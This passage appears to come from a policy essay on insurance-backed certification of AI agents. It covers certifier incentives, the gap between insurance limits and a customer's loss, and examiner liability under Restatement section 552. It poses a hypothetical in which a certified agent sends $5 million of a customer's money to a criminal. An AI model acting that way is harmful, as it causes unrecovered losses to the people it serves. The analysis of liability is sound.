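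The partnership combines accountants' experience of giving opinions with an underwriter's experience of pricing losses, which the Illinois law does not bring together. AIUC has a reason to reject weak systems if it also stands to lose money when a certified system fails. If it only earns fees for certificates, its incentives are closer to those of any other certifier whose clients can go elsewhere.

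A certificate doesn't determine who bears the loss if it is wrong. Suppose a company deploys a certified agent, and the agent sends $5 million of a customer's money to a criminal. The customer would normally claim against the company first. If the company has $500,000 and an insurance policy that pays up to $1 million for this kind of loss, the customer recovers $1.5 million and is still short $3.5 million.

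The customer could recover the rest from a careless examiner under section 552 of the *Restatement* only if they were among the people the certificate was meant to guide. A buyer who wants more certainty before relying on the certificate can ask which firm signs the opinion, whether the opinion is addressed to customers, and what the insurance excludes.

Business risk also differs from the catastrophic risk in the state laws. An agent that overpays suppliers causes losses that an insurer can estimate from past claims and cover. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon could cause more than $1 billion in damage, far more than an ordinary business policy would pay. If a certificate were wrong about such a risk, the victims would bear most of the loss unless the developer or a government could pay.
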